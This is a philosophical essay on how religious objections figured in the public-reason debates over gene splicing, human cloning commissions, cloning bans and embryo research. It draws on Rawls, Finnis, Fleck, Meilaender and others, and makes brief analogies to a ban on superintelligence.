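Temperance campaigners objected mainly to what alcohol did to people. In 1980 American religious leaders worried that scientists were taking over the work of the creator, which is closer to the worry about superintelligence. On 16 June the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a bacterium that a scientist had engineered to break down oil. Four days later the general secretaries of the National Council of Churches (Protestant), the Synagogue Council of America (Jewish) and the United States Catholic Conference signed a joint letter. They warned of "a new era of fundamental danger" and predicted that people who "would play God will be tempted as never before".

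*Splicing Life* (1982), the President's Commission report that answered the letter, reprints it in full. Apart from the phrase about playing God and a passing reference to human responsibility to God, nothing in the letter requires religious belief. The leaders asked who would decide what was good for people once companies could engineer new organisms, and who would suffer if something went wrong. They pointed out that regulators could ban a chemical such as DDT, but nobody could recall an organism that reproduces. They distrusted the profit motive, and they expected some people to try to "correct" human minds and societies by genetic means. The leaders wanted President Carter to let a broad range of citizens advise the government, Congress to revise patent law, and governments to write international guidelines together, but they did not ask for a ban.

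Carter's science adviser passed the request to the President's Commission, a panel, mostly of doctors, that studied ethical problems in medicine. The commissioners left out laboratory accidents, which other bodies were already investigating, and focused on how gene splicing might affect human beings and their values.

### Taking "playing God" apart

The President's Commission began by asking the three religious organizations to appoint scholars who could explain any uniquely theological grounds for concern about gene splicing. The scholars thought the technique raised questions of responsibility, but they did not think God had forbidden it. They said that in the biblical religions, human beings are in some sense co-creators with God and have a duty to use their abilities for human benefit. On this view, giving up a technique that might cure hereditary disease would be ethically doubtful.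 Pope John Paul II had earlier criticized genetic engineering, but in October 1982 he also supported its use against such diseases, though he condemned experiments on human embryos.

The commissioners thought people were using the phrase itself for several different ideas. One was awe that scientists were close to understanding the machinery of life, knowledge that seemed godlike. But someone can feel awe at research without objecting to it.

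Another objection was that gene splicing arrogantly interferes with nature. The commissioners replied that if interfering means changing what would otherwise have happened, then eyeglasses interfere with nature too. If it means breaking the laws of nature, nobody can do it, and some religious thinkers would call it hubris to think we could, since they believe only God works miracles. An objector might mean that gene splicing goes against God's purposes as the natural order reveals them. That would be a real objection, but it needs a supporting reason, and none of the appointed scholars had offered one.

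People also used the phrase for creating new life forms by crossing species barriers. The commissioners observed that farmers had long crossed species, and that anyone who thinks this wrong in itself has to condemn mules and tangelos. They took two related worries more seriously. Engineered hybrids, unlike mules, might be able to reproduce, so a mistake could spread beyond anyone's control. People might also breed partly human creatures to work as slaves. The more human abilities such a creature had, the more useful it would be and the worse it would be to enslave it.

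The commissioners concluded that the "rational kernel" of the warning is that people who know how to do something may still lack the knowledge to foresee the results or the wisdom to cope with them. They compared this to the Socratic advice to "know thyself."

Philosophers call this a translation, a restatement of a religious argument whose force doesn't depend on accepting the religion. It probably captures what many worried people had in mind. But the translated argument is about consequences, while the original seemed to be about the act itself. A person who thinks humans have no right to redesign living things won't withdraw the objection when biologists get better at predicting the results. The commissioners acknowledged that where people object to genetic manipulation as such, balancing risks against benefits "makes little sense", but they still gave most of the chapter to consequences.

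The commissioners also discussed some consequences that went well beyond safety. Parents who could improve a child's genes might feel obliged to do so. Citing Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, the commissioners asked whether a society that tries to make up for bad luck in people's family circumstances should also make up for bad luck in their genes. They worried about eugenics, the temptation to treat social problems as genetic defects, and university biologists with money in biotechnology companies. Citizens of any religion could share these concerns, most of which fit easily under Rawls's political values.

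The commissioners put off the question of whether mixing human and animal genetic material could be wrong in itself. They said it deserved serious study and depended on what makes human beings unique, but they did not expect anyone to be able to create the troubling kinds of hybrid in the foreseeable future. They recommended continuing oversight by a body that scientists would not dominate, and found no reason to call any current or planned form of genetic engineering "intrinsically wrong or irreligious per se". "Irreligious" is a strange word for a government panel to use. The panel could properly say that a religious objection gave the law no reason to act, but whether gene splicing offends God was a question for the churches, and the commissioners could answer it only by relying on the scholars they had consulted.

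The clergy did not settle the question either. In 1983 the activist Jeremy Rifkin, co-author of *Who Should Play God?*, promoted a resolution by religious leaders against altering human genes. According to The Washington Post's *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* (1983), he said that they feared eugenics and doubted that anyone could stop the process once it had begun. But the Post found that some of the leaders might not agree with the wording. Rabbi Wolfe Kelman, who headed the international association of Conservative rabbis, said only that tampering with God's creation must be "very carefully circumscribed". In Christianity Today's *Should Christians Oppose Genetic Engineering?*, Lewis Bird of the Christian Medical Society argues that God permits people, as his "vice-regents", to reshape living organisms as part of their stewardship. A legislator who wanted to write God's view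 of genetic engineering into law would have had to choose between these views.

### Did the commissions thin out the debate?

In *Playing God?*, Evans (2001), a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that the debate over genetic engineering got worse when commissions took it over, because people stopped debating which ends the technology should serve and debated only the means to ends they already assumed. In what he calls a "thick" debate, people debate their ultimate values and whether a technique is consistent with them. In a "thin" debate, they ask whether the technique is the most effective way to reach a fixed goal.

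Half of Evans's explanation is professional rivalry. In the 1950s geneticists discussed improving the human species fairly openly. In the mid-1960s theologians began to challenge that goal, and their warnings alarmed the public enough for legislators to consider restrictions. The scientists responded by reducing their stated aim to the relief of suffering, which hardly anyone opposes. They also steered the argument towards advisory commissions, whose members worked from a short list of accepted ends: autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm. Bioethics grew into a profession by supplying this kind of reasoning. *Bioethics as a Governance Practice* describes the other half, which is that government officials wanted a body of knowledge that could be presented as a common morality for a pluralist society.

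So officials wanted something close to public reason, and in Evans's account they got a poor version of it. Summarizing his early findings in the Louisville Institute's *Playing God?*, Evans reported that whole styles of secular argument had declined along with religious ones, including the deontological style, which judges acts by duties and principles and not just by results. Rawls would not have recommended that. He excluded comprehensive doctrines, but he expected citizens to argue at length about what justice requires, and the objection that a practice would be unjust even if it worked is a good public reason.

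*Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?* (Wolpe 2003) praises the book but argues that its case depends partly on definitions. Evans doesn't count people who argue about ultimate ends as bioethicists, which excludes several of the field's founders and makes the rest look shallow. Wolpe's more important reply is that a public commission in a liberal democracy may be the wrong place for such arguments. Americans discuss ultimate ends in newspapers, in pulpits and around watercoolers, and he thinks a panel that recommends legislation should probably leave the subject to those settings. This resembles Rawls's distinction between the public political forum and the background culture.

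Another reviewer, Ritola, suspects that the theologians' slogan, "playing God", was too weak to last under any system. In a 2003 review that shares the book's title, *Playing God?*, Ritola points out that people play God daily if the phrase covers every manipulation of nature, and can never do so if it covers only supernatural acts. The phrase has no value as an argument until somebody gives it a meaning between these extremes.

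*Splicing Life* gives each side some support. It does address ultimate ends, discussing human nature at length and quoting C. S. Lewis's warning that one generation might gain power over all later ones. But it usually recommends further study of questions about ends, and it reaches its firm conclusions by weighing consequences. Kaebnick (2017), in *Public Practices and Personal Perspectives*, recalls a similar observation from the philosopher John Arras, who served on a later presidential commission and said how hard it is for such a body not to do "paint-by-numbers ethics". On the other hand, the commissioners had invited the churches to supply a theological case against gene splicing, and the churches' scholars declined to make one.

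### Dolly and the sunset clause

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult. They had put the nucleus of one of the adult's cells into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, a method called somatic cell nuclear transfer. President Bill Clinton quickly barred federal funding for attempts to clone human beings and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to review the issue. The commission published its report, *Cloning Human Beings* (1997), in June.

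The advisers gave religion its own chapter. On 13 and 14 March they heard from Catholic, Protestant, Jewish and Muslim thinkers, and they also commissioned a survey of religious opinion. *Religious Perspectives on Human Cloning* (Campbell, 1997), the resulting survey, goes back to the 1960s, when two Protestant theologians took opposite sides. Joseph Fletcher thought cloning could be better than the "genetic roulette" of sex, because a child made in a laboratory is deliberately chosen. Paul Ramsey had five objections, which Campbell sorts by who is wronged. Three concern relations between people, as Ramsey thought cloning would need managed breeding, involve experiments on the unborn and turn procreation into a kind of production. The other two concern relations with God, as he saw cloning as a sin of pride and an attempt by human beings to create themselves.

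Ramsey's list shows how much of a theologian's case can be accepted without the theology. Anyone can object to dangerous experiments on children who cannot consent. The objection about procreation is harder to share because Ramsey based it partly on a Christian view of sex, but many secular people also dislike the idea of manufactured children. The last two objections have no force for someone who doesn't believe in God.

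The witnesses of 1997 disagreed about human cloning. Lisa Cahill, who spoke about the Catholic tradition, called it a "genuine revolution" and saw it as a sharp break with existing fertility treatments. Two rabbis, Elliot Dorff and Moshe Tendler, thought cloning could be easier to accept under Jewish law than donated sperm or eggs, which carry a risk that close relatives will unknowingly marry. Abdulaziz Sachedina reported a consensus among Islamic scholars in favour of some therapeutic uses, although Muslim thinkers also worried about cloning that separated parenthood from marriage. Campbell concluded that there was no single religious view of cloning.

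Given that testimony, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission could not have based a law on religious teaching. It held that policymakers should understand and respect religious views, but it did not treat those views as grounds for binding everyone. It relied instead on safety, because Dolly was the only success in nearly 280 attempts and nobody knew what the failures would look like in human beings. The commissioners therefore called it morally unacceptable "at this time" to try to create a child by cloning, and recommended a federal ban covering both private clinics and public laboratories.

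People who agreed on little else disliked this choice. Baptist Press reported that the commissioners had sought "the common ground of safety concerns" and pointed out that private clinics could go on cloning embryos as long as they did not try to make babies. An advocacy group critical of the biotechnology industry, now called the ETC Group, complained that the commissioners had "sidestepped all the tough ethical issues" and had signaled the industry to go ahead.

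Philosophers also object that even the safety argument is less neutral than it looks. A child born by cloning would never have existed otherwise, so if she has health problems but is still glad to be alive, it is hard to say that cloning made her worse off. The commissioners rejected this reasoning because it compares existing with not existing, and they doubted that anyone can make that comparison sensibly. I think most parents and doctors would agree with them.

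The proposed law also had a sunset clause, under which it would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. This follows from the argument for the ban, since legislators who ban something because it is too dangerous at present ought to check later whether it still is. The commissioners wanted time for laboratory results, but they also thought that concerns about the psychological effects on cloned children and about society's values deserved further public discussion. A deadline would force Congress to return to those concerns. It would also require the ban's supporters to act if they wanted to keep it.

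Clinton sent Congress a bill along these lines on the day he received the report, with a *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (1997). Notes from the White House Domestic Policy Council list the bill's five-year sunset as one of its strengths, because opinion about cloning might change as it had about artificial insemination, heart transplants and test-tube babies. That possibility gives somebody who thinks cloning offends God a reason to distrust the clause.

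### The 2002 council on dignity and repugnance

In November 2001 George W. Bush established the President's Council on Bioethics and chose the physician and philosopher Leon Kass to chair it. In his order, Bush asked the members to inquire into the "human and moral significance" of new technologies and did not require them to agree. At their first meeting they spent a session on a short story by Nathaniel Hawthorne. This was much closer to the thick debate whose absence Evans had regretted.

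Kass already had a well-known position on cloning. In a 1997 essay in *The New Republic*, he conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people have overcome many of their revulsions. But he thought that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". He compared cloning to incest between a father and a consenting adult daughter. Most people are more certain that such incest is wrong than they are of any explanation why.

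The comparison is good, but it doesn't help much with the law. People have felt just as certain that interracial marriage was wrong, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has argued that disgust is too unreliable to justify punishing anyone. As a public reason, repugnance also has the same defect as private revelation, because it gives citizens who don't share it nothing to consider.

The Council's members tried to explain the revulsion in *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, their report of July 2002. They agreed that cloning to produce children was unsafe, but they also called it morally unacceptable for reasons that would remain even if it became safe. They argued that a cloned child would grow up under expectations set by the life of the person whose genes she shared. Her place in the family would be confusing, since a woman who cloned herself would be raising her own genetic twin. Parents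 would be choosing a child's whole genetic makeup in advance, which the members saw as closer to manufacture than to having a baby, and a society that accepted this might come to treat children as products.

Some of these arguments concern the child's interests, and a person of any religion can weigh them. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who was not religious, made a similar argument about freedom. Arguments of this kind depend on predictions that could turn out wrong. Identical twins cope well enough, and a clone might too. The argument about manufacture depends less on predictions and more on an ideal of what having children should be, which makes it harder to share. Rawls would probably have treated it as part of a comprehensive doctrine, whether a rabbi or an atheist made it.

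All the members of the Council supported a ban on cloning to produce children, but they divided over cloning embryos for medical research, which destroys the embryos. According to Meilaender's *On Bioethics in Public* (2009), ten members favoured a moratorium and seven wanted the research to go ahead once regulations were in place. But three of the ten did not want a permanent ban, so supporters of the research could also say, correctly, that most of the Council opposed one.

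### Meilaender on religious voices

Gilbert Meilaender, a Lutheran theologian who served on the Council from beginning to end, had also testified about cloning in 1997. When the Council first met, a *Washington Post* article quoted a fear that it might help "codify fundamentalist views into law". Meilaender answers that the disagreement over research was not between religious conservatives and secular liberals. He also defends religious argument in principle. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin had objected to his habit of calling a child a "gift", because she thought such language was religious and would stop conversation among people of different beliefs. He replies that people can describe a child that way and then argue about whether the description is true. Sandel, who also sat on the Council, noted that people speak of an athlete's gift without assuming that God gave it.

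Even if a full account of the word does depend on religion, Meilaender sees no reason to exclude it, since secular bioethicists have a "buried metaphysic" of their own, for example in their assumptions about autonomy. Everyone starts from a particular standpoint, he argues, and a Christian may see from his something that is true of all human beings.

This is persuasive as an account of how people learn from each other, but it is less clear that it applies to a body that recommends criminal laws. Meilaender stresses that the Council's main job was to educate and that elected officials made policy. Kass saw it a little differently, calling the Council, "in the best sense of the term, a political body" (quoted in Brown's *Three Ways to Politicize Bioethics*). *Against Public‐Facing Religious Bio‐Restrictionism* argues that if a religious view on a policy board has any real influence, the resulting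 policy will be more restrictive than it would otherwise be, and people who reasonably reject that religion will have to live with the restriction.

Rawls's proviso deals with most of this. Meilaender may call children gifts in the Council's meetings and reports, but if the Council recommends prison for people who clone, somebody has to supply public reasons strong enough to justify the penalty without the religious ones. The Council gave one public reason, safety, and arguably a second, concern for the cloned child. These may not have been enough to justify a *permanent* ban.

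### Why Congress never passed a ban

Despite this agreement, Congress tried several times to pass a law against cloning babies and failed. In 1998 the Senate considered a bill against creating cloned human embryos for any purpose, but only 42 senators voted to move it forward, and it needed 60. In July 2001 the House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 265 votes to 162. It set penalties of up to ten years in prison, and a fine of at least a million dollars for anyone who cloned for profit. On the same day the House rejected an alternative that would have banned only cloning for birth. In 2002 the Senate had rival bills, one for each kind of ban, but voted on neither. The House passed a total ban again in 2003.

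Congress deadlocked over cloning because each side's second choice was no law at all. Opponents of embryo research most wanted a total ban, and many of them preferred no law to a ban only on cloning for birth. Supporters of the research most wanted the narrower ban and preferred no law to a total one. Neither side had 60 votes in the Senate, so neither ban passed.

Meilaender explains why people who thought cloning babies was wrong rejected a law that banned only that, and considered it worse than no law. If scientists may clone an embryo but nobody may implant it, the law in effect requires its destruction. He describes this as creating a class of human beings "whom it is a crime not to destroy", and notes that American abortion law, which permitted the destruction of a fetus, had never required it. The argument works only if an embryo is a human being in the morally important sense, which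 was what the two sides disagreed about.

Tactics also mattered. Meilaender suspects that researchers supported a ban on cloned babies to keep room for research on cloned embryos. Their opponents had an interest in keeping the two issues together, because the public's horror of cloned babies was their best help in stopping the research. Even the Council's proposed moratorium disappointed some of these opponents. In Christianity Today's *Cloning*, Carrie Gordon Earll of the evangelical group Focus on the Family calls it "only a stopgap measure".

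At a 2002 forum recorded in the Pew Research Center's *Moral Status of the Human Embryo*, the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner urged Christian groups on both sides to compromise and work together for a law that would limit the number of embryos researchers used and bring private research under public scrutiny. He pointed out that without such a law a private company could do almost anything it liked. Each group would have had to accept a law it thought inadequate, and Congress did not enact one.

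California did pass a five-year ban on human cloning in 1997, much as the national advisers had suggested. The sunset clause forced a review, and in 2002, after a state committee had studied the subject, the legislature made the ban on cloning for birth permanent and allowed cloning for research.

The same dispute reached the United Nations. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies, which almost every government could have supported. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on a treaty that also covered research embryos, and in 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79 to put off the decision. The General Assembly gave up on a treaty and in March 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life".

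In the declaration, "inasmuch as" can mean "because", which would condemn all cloning, or "to the extent that", which would let a government decide that research cloning is compatible with dignity and continue to allow it. Britain, which licensed such research, still voted against the text. The two sides could also use the word "dignity" to mean different things, so it did not bring them to agreement.

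### If cloning became safe

In 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, two healthy macaques from 79 embryos placed in 21 surrogate mothers. Nobody could responsibly offer a patient those odds, so the safety argument of 1997 still holds. But suppose cloned monkeys eventually turn out as healthy as any others, and a doctor asks permission to clone a child for an infertile couple.

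If safety was the only reason for the ban, the doctor now has a strong case. She can present her data, and if her critics find no flaws in them, the state has no reason left to threaten her with prison. If the reason was that cloning turns children into products, her data are irrelevant, because a healthy clone is still one that somebody designed. They are also irrelevant if the reason was that God forbids cloning. She could get either of these bans lifted only by persuading people to give up the belief behind it.

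A permanent ban need not be religious. The ban on slavery can be permanent because slavery wrongs the enslaved person, however well the owner behaves, and citizens of any faith can identify the victim. No discovery about how to treat slaves kindly would justify repealing it. Someone who wants a permanent ban on cloning needs a similar account of how cloning wrongs a healthy, well-loved child. The Council's members tried to give one, but I don't think it comes close to the case against slavery.

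The members also made a cleverer argument, based on safety, for something close to a permanent ban. However good the results in animals, the first human attempts would still be experiments on children who had not agreed to take part. The members therefore saw no ethical way to find out whether cloning children could ever become safe. This argument relies entirely on public reasons. A supporter of a permanent ban on superintelligence could borrow it, since fully testing whether people can control such a system may require building one.

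However, the argument has been wrong before. In the early 1970s Ramsey and Kass both used it against in vitro fertilization, arguing that nobody could know the risks to the child without first taking them. Doctors went ahead, Louise Brown was born healthy in 1978, and millions of children have since been born by the same method.

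## Embryo research: is the claim that an embryo is a person religious?

In vitro fertilization also left clinics with embryos that nobody planned to implant. Scientists wanted to use some of these embryos in research that would destroy them, and many religious citizens wanted the law to prevent it. These opponents argued that an embryo is a human being and that nobody may kill one human being to help another. They rarely relied on a divine command. But most people who believe this about embryos are religious, so critics have called the argument religious too. Critics could make the same objection to a ban on superintelligence if most of its supporters were devout.

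### What the laws restrict

In 1996 Congress added the Dickey–Wicker amendment to the bill that funds the federal health department. It bars the department from paying for research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos, and Congress has renewed it every year since. Companies and private donors may still pay for such research, because the amendment doesn't make it a crime.

The amendment began to matter much more in 1998, when scientists first grew human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into almost any tissue. Taking the cells destroyed the embryos, which were five or six days old (Baker Institute, *Politics and Policies Guiding Human Embryo Research in the United States*, 2022). On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the government would fund research only on stem cell lines from embryos that scientists had already destroyed.

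Critics called the date arbitrary. A writer in The American Prospect added that people who think destroying an embryo is murder can't escape complicity by choosing a deadline. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (2003), a staff working paper, reports that Bush's defenders replied that nobody could undo past destruction, but federal money might encourage more of it, and a later deadline would have given laboratories a reason to hurry. This reply explains the date well enough for someone who already thinks the destruction is wrong. In July 2006 Congress passed a bill to fund research on newer lines from embryos left over at fertility clinics, and Bush used his first veto to block it. Barack Obama lifted the 2001 limit in 2009, but Dickey–Wicker stayed in force.

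Britain instead permits research on embryos but makes scientists stop at 14 days. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed this limit in 1984, and Parliament enacted it in 1990. According to the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), scientists must stop sooner if the primitive streak appears. The streak is a line of cells that marks the body's future axis, and it forms at about the last point when an embryo can split into twins. Warnock wanted a number that was easy to enforce, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14".

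Many other countries adopted the limit, some by statute and some only through ethical guidelines. For most of its history it did not restrict research in practice. As Greely (2022) points out in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than about seven days, but several groups have now reached 12 or 13. PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the HFEA also wants power to approve longer projects case by case. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British body, recommended a maximum of 30 days. Either change would need an act of Parliament, so the limit is still 14 days.

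The Netherlands is also loosening its rules. In November 2026 its senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research into infertility and hereditary illness. Darroch (2026), in *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research*, reports that two Christian parties opposed the bill as a violation of the sanctity of life.

### The case that the premise is religious

The ethicist Ronald Green headed the ethics board of a company that worked on stem cells. In *Political Interventions in U.S. Human Embryo Research* (2010), he blames "religiously informed" positions for thirty years of political interference, which he says began when the Reagan administration ignored a federal ethics board. He argues that both bans and funding limits put some citizens' religious views ahead of the health needs of almost everyone, and so violate Rawls's ideal of civility.

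Fleck (2024), in *Public Reason, Bioethics, and Public Policy*, gives a fuller version. Leonard Fleck, a philosopher at Michigan State University, argues roughly as follows:

1. A coercive law needs a justification that doesn't depend on a comprehensive doctrine.
2. The case for banning research that destroys embryos depends on the claim that an embryo is a person with a right not to be killed.
3. That claim depends on a comprehensive doctrine, whether its supporters say that the embryo has a soul, that it is sacred or that it is a "rational substance".
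4. Therefore the claim can't justify the ban.

The argument works better against a ban than against Dickey–Wicker, which withholds federal funding without making the research a crime. The staff of the President's Council on Bioethics noted that the government routinely declines to pay for things it allows. Green can answer that sick people have a claim on public research money, but many spending decisions fall outside the fundamental questions to which Rawls applied public reason.

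Premise 2 is also too strong. A citizen might think an embryo is less than a person but still deserves some protection. The HFEA takes such a view in *Modernising fertility law*, where it bases the embryo's "special status" on its potential, which distinguishes it from other human tissue. But this status could hardly justify a total ban, so people who want one usually do need to claim that an embryo is a person.

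### The reply from embryology

John Finnis, a Catholic legal philosopher who taught at Oxford and Notre Dame, rejects premise 3. In Finnis (1998), in *Public Reason, Abortion, and Cloning*, he sets out an argument about the first three months of pregnancy and condemns lethal experiments on "test-tube babies" on the same principle. Applied to research, it runs:

1. Every human being has an equal right to life.
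2. A human embryo is a human being, as embryology shows.
3. Therefore an embryo has an equal right to life.
4. The law should protect everyone who has this right from deliberate killing, so it should forbid research that destroys embryos.

None of these steps mentions God, scripture or a soul. Robert George, a legal philosopher at Princeton, makes the same case and concentrates on the biology. First Things' *Eloquent and Cogent Description of the Human Embryo* quotes an essay in which he and two colleagues call an organism "a dynamic whole" that sustains itself. On this view an embryo differs from a skin cell or an egg, which is only part of someone's body. An essay from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, complained that people misdescribe the dispute as religion against science (EPPC 2005). According to the essay, opponents of the research cite embryology, while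 scientists often appeal to feeling by talking about loved ones with terrible diseases.

One biological objection to premise 2 is that an embryo can still divide into twins during its first two weeks, so it may not yet be one individual. George and others reply that a flatworm is a single animal even though it can become two if cut in half. If "human being" means a living human organism, premise 2 looks fairly secure.

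Most defenders of the research therefore reject premise 1, at least if it covers every human organism from its first day. They think a right to life depends on something an embryo lacks, such as sentience or self-awareness. Finnis answers that newborn babies aren't self-aware either, and that if rights depended on abilities people can already use, infants and some people with mental disabilities would lose theirs. He thinks people are equal because each has a "radical capacity" to reason, love and choose, which every human organism has from conception, even before it can use that capacity.

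Finnis asks whether this belief is religious. He answers that it comes from close attention to the world, which he thinks leads people both to religion and to good science. An atheist won't find that reassuring, but the reply about newborns doesn't depend on it, so an unbeliever can follow that reply, look for a flaw and perhaps be persuaded.

Rawls might still exclude the idea of a radical capacity, because it belongs to a philosophical tradition, going back to Aquinas and Aristotle, that many reasonable people reject. He would then be excluding it as philosophy, just as he would exclude utilitarianism. So Fleck could be right that the premise isn't a public reason even if Green is wrong to trace it to religion.

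### Fires, freezers and lost embryos

Fleck concedes that there is "nothing religious" about the phrase "unborn human being", which Mississippi used in the abortion law that the Supreme Court upheld in 2022. But he argues that hardly anyone behaves as if embryos were unborn human beings.

In one of Fleck's examples, a researcher in a burning laboratory can save either her five-year-old daughter or a tank of a thousand frozen embryos. Everyone agrees that she should save the girl, which would be a strange choice if each embryo counted as much as a child. Fleck also cites estimates that 40 to 60 percent of conceptions never lead to a birth. He puts the American loss at more than six million embryos a year, based on the top of that range; the bottom gives fewer than three million. If newborns died in such numbers, governments would treat it as an emergency, but even people who think embryos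 are persons don't ask governments to respond to the loss of embryos that way.

Fleck's opponents answer that these cases concern whom to save, while the law on research concerns whom one may kill. A mother may save her own child before several strangers without thinking that anyone may experiment on the strangers. This is a fair reply to the fire example. It is less convincing about the lost embryos, because people who can't save everyone usually regret it and look for a cure. Still, Fleck's examples show at most that people don't fully believe that an embryo is a person. That doesn't make the claim false, since many true moral claims have had half-hearted supporters.

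Fleck then claims that he was never an embryo. The embryo had his DNA, but he came into being gradually, through consciousness, language and relationships with others. Destroying the embryo, he says, would have harmed nobody. He calls this a scientific fact and holds that nothing in his discussion relies on a comprehensive doctrine.

But no experiment could establish it. Philosophers have long disputed what a person is, and some hold that each of us is an organism that was once an embryo. Fleck's theory may well be better than Finnis's, but both are theories about what makes someone the same individual over time. It is hard to see why Fleck may rely on his theory in making law if Finnis may not rely on his.

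### Can public reason avoid the question?

If public reason excludes both theories, citizens have no way to say whether an embryo is among the people the law must protect. The incompleteness objection is that public reason can't answer some fundamental questions, such as this one, without drawing on the doctrines it excludes. This is a serious problem for Rawls, who wanted political values alone to settle nearly all such questions.

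Supporters of research often try to avoid the question of whether an embryo is a person by appealing to the relief of suffering or to scientists' freedom of inquiry. The staff of the President's Council on Bioethics observed that anyone who does this "seems almost by necessity to assume" that the embryo lacks full human status. Nobody weighs the benefits of a cure against the lives of toddlers, because doctors may not kill toddlers for research. A person who weighs embryos against cures has therefore already decided that embryos do not have the same status as toddlers.

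Finnis directs a similar argument at Rawls, whose theory protects infants even though they can't yet cooperate. Finnis asks why that protection should start at birth, when a baby is much the same the day before. He thinks a doctrine that protects children from birth is no less comprehensive than one that protects them earlier.

Rawls discussed abortion only briefly. In a footnote to *Political Liberalism* he named three relevant political values: due respect for human life, the orderly reproduction of society over time, and the equality of women. He thought any reasonable balance of these would give a woman a right to abortion in the first three months, and he called a doctrine that denied this right "to that extent unreasonable". Finnis objected that Rawls had condemned the opposing argument without saying which step was wrong.

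Rawls later said that the footnote expressed his opinion and was not meant as an argument. He pointed instead to an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She reasoned that restrictions on abortion severely limit women's liberty, that the state may not impose severe limits for reasons people can reasonably reject, and that women can reasonably reject the claim that a fetus has a right to life from conception. Finnis accepts that these women may be reasonable people in general, but argues that their view of the fetus can still be unreasonable.

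Thomson's argument is also much weaker for laboratory research, where no woman is pregnant. The law restrains a scientist who wants to do an experiment, and women's equality is hardly at stake. Of Rawls's three values, due respect for human life matters most here, and nobody can say how much respect an embryo is due without a view of what it is.

Cardinal Joseph Bernardin, the Catholic archbishop of Chicago, argued for legal limits on abortion by appealing to public peace, essential human rights and a community's shared moral standards. Rawls accepted that this argument had the form of public reason, though he left open whether it was sound. So he did not think an argument for a restrictive law became religious because a cardinal made it. Green needs more than his opponents' religious affiliations to show that they violate the duty of civility.

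Micah Schwartzman, a law professor, replied to the incompleteness objection in 2004 by distinguishing two cases. In the first, citizens have public reasons on both sides and weigh them differently. He sees no special difficulty there, since they can vote. In the second, which is rarer, they lack the public reasons to reach any answer. Even then, he thinks they should use some agreed way of deciding, or postpone the decision, rather than turn to their comprehensive doctrines. Such a procedure might produce a compromise like the 14-day limit. But if Finnis is right that embryos are people, that compromise allows people to be killed while it is in force.

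The philosopher Jeremy Williams argued in 2015 that public reason does give an answer on abortion. If nobody may appeal to the status of the fetus, the remaining values favour the woman and support abortion rights with very few limits. Few defenders of Rawls should welcome this answer, because it treats the fetus as if it had no status, when the theory was supposed to take no position, and makes even limits on late abortions hard to justify.

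A better solution is to allow arguments about moral status into public reason when they rely on evidence and values that other citizens can examine. Official bodies already use such arguments. In 1994 a panel advising the National Institutes of Health took what the Center for American Progress describes as a "pluralistic approach", which doesn't rest an embryo's status on any single feature. The panel concluded that embryos deserve respect but are not morally equivalent to human beings, which is a view of moral status that people can argue with. Citizens can't use public reason to decide what the law should do about embryos without some such view, so defenders of public reason should state theirs openly.

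### Who sorts the reasons

Ethics bodies have often relied on scientists to tell them which reasons are public. The historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut studied how people distinguished public reasons from other reasons in American debates over embryo research. His work covers settings from public ethics bodies to state referendums, according to CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University. He finds that scientific authority helped to define which disagreements counted as reasonable, and therefore which arguments counted as secular or religious. He argues that political theorists have mostly failed to notice this.

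Scientific vocabulary can imply a moral judgment. Some advocates of research called an embryo in its first two weeks a "pre-embryo". The Catholic magazine America reports that Meilaender urged the National Bioethics Advisory Commission not to hide behind the word, and to admit that an embryo is an embryo if it wanted to recommend funding. An official who adopts the term may think she is only using correct biology, but it suggests that nothing of moral importance exists yet.

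In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor points out that the public learns about the benefits of longer experiments on embryos from the scientists who want to do them. She thinks scientists' earlier promises about stem cells now look exaggerated. She also wonders whether the 14-day rule was ever a moral limit, since scientists began asking for an extension as soon as it started to restrict them. Some of the promised benefits may be real, but a forecast of cures needs the same scrutiny as a theory of personhood.

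Søren Holm, a bioethicist at Manchester, makes a related complaint about his own field in *Policing the borders of bioethics* (2025). He argues that bioethicists use Rawls to keep religious arguments out of their discipline. They treat "public" as if it meant "secular", though Rawls excluded secular doctrines too. Holm quotes one author who admits in a footnote that utilitarian and Kantian considerations are just as sectarian as religious ones but then excludes only the religious ones, and he calls this hypocritical.

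He also says they apply the rule far outside politics. In 2018 the editor of the journal *Developing World Bioethics* announced limits on purely religious articles. Others have demanded public reasons from individual doctors who refuse to take part in a procedure, although those doctors are only using a right the law already gives them.

Holm treats Fleck as a more faithful reader of Rawls, and Fleck does say in *Bioethics, Public Reason, and Religion* (2022) that citizens making policy should set aside secular doctrines as well. But Holm points out that this would exclude a lot, since most bioethicists argue from some moral theory and few are ready to give theirs up when they advise on legislation. He would apply the rule to everyone, but only in debates about public policy. He also warns that bioethicists who never read religious arguments won't be able to answer them in countries where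 voters find them persuasive.

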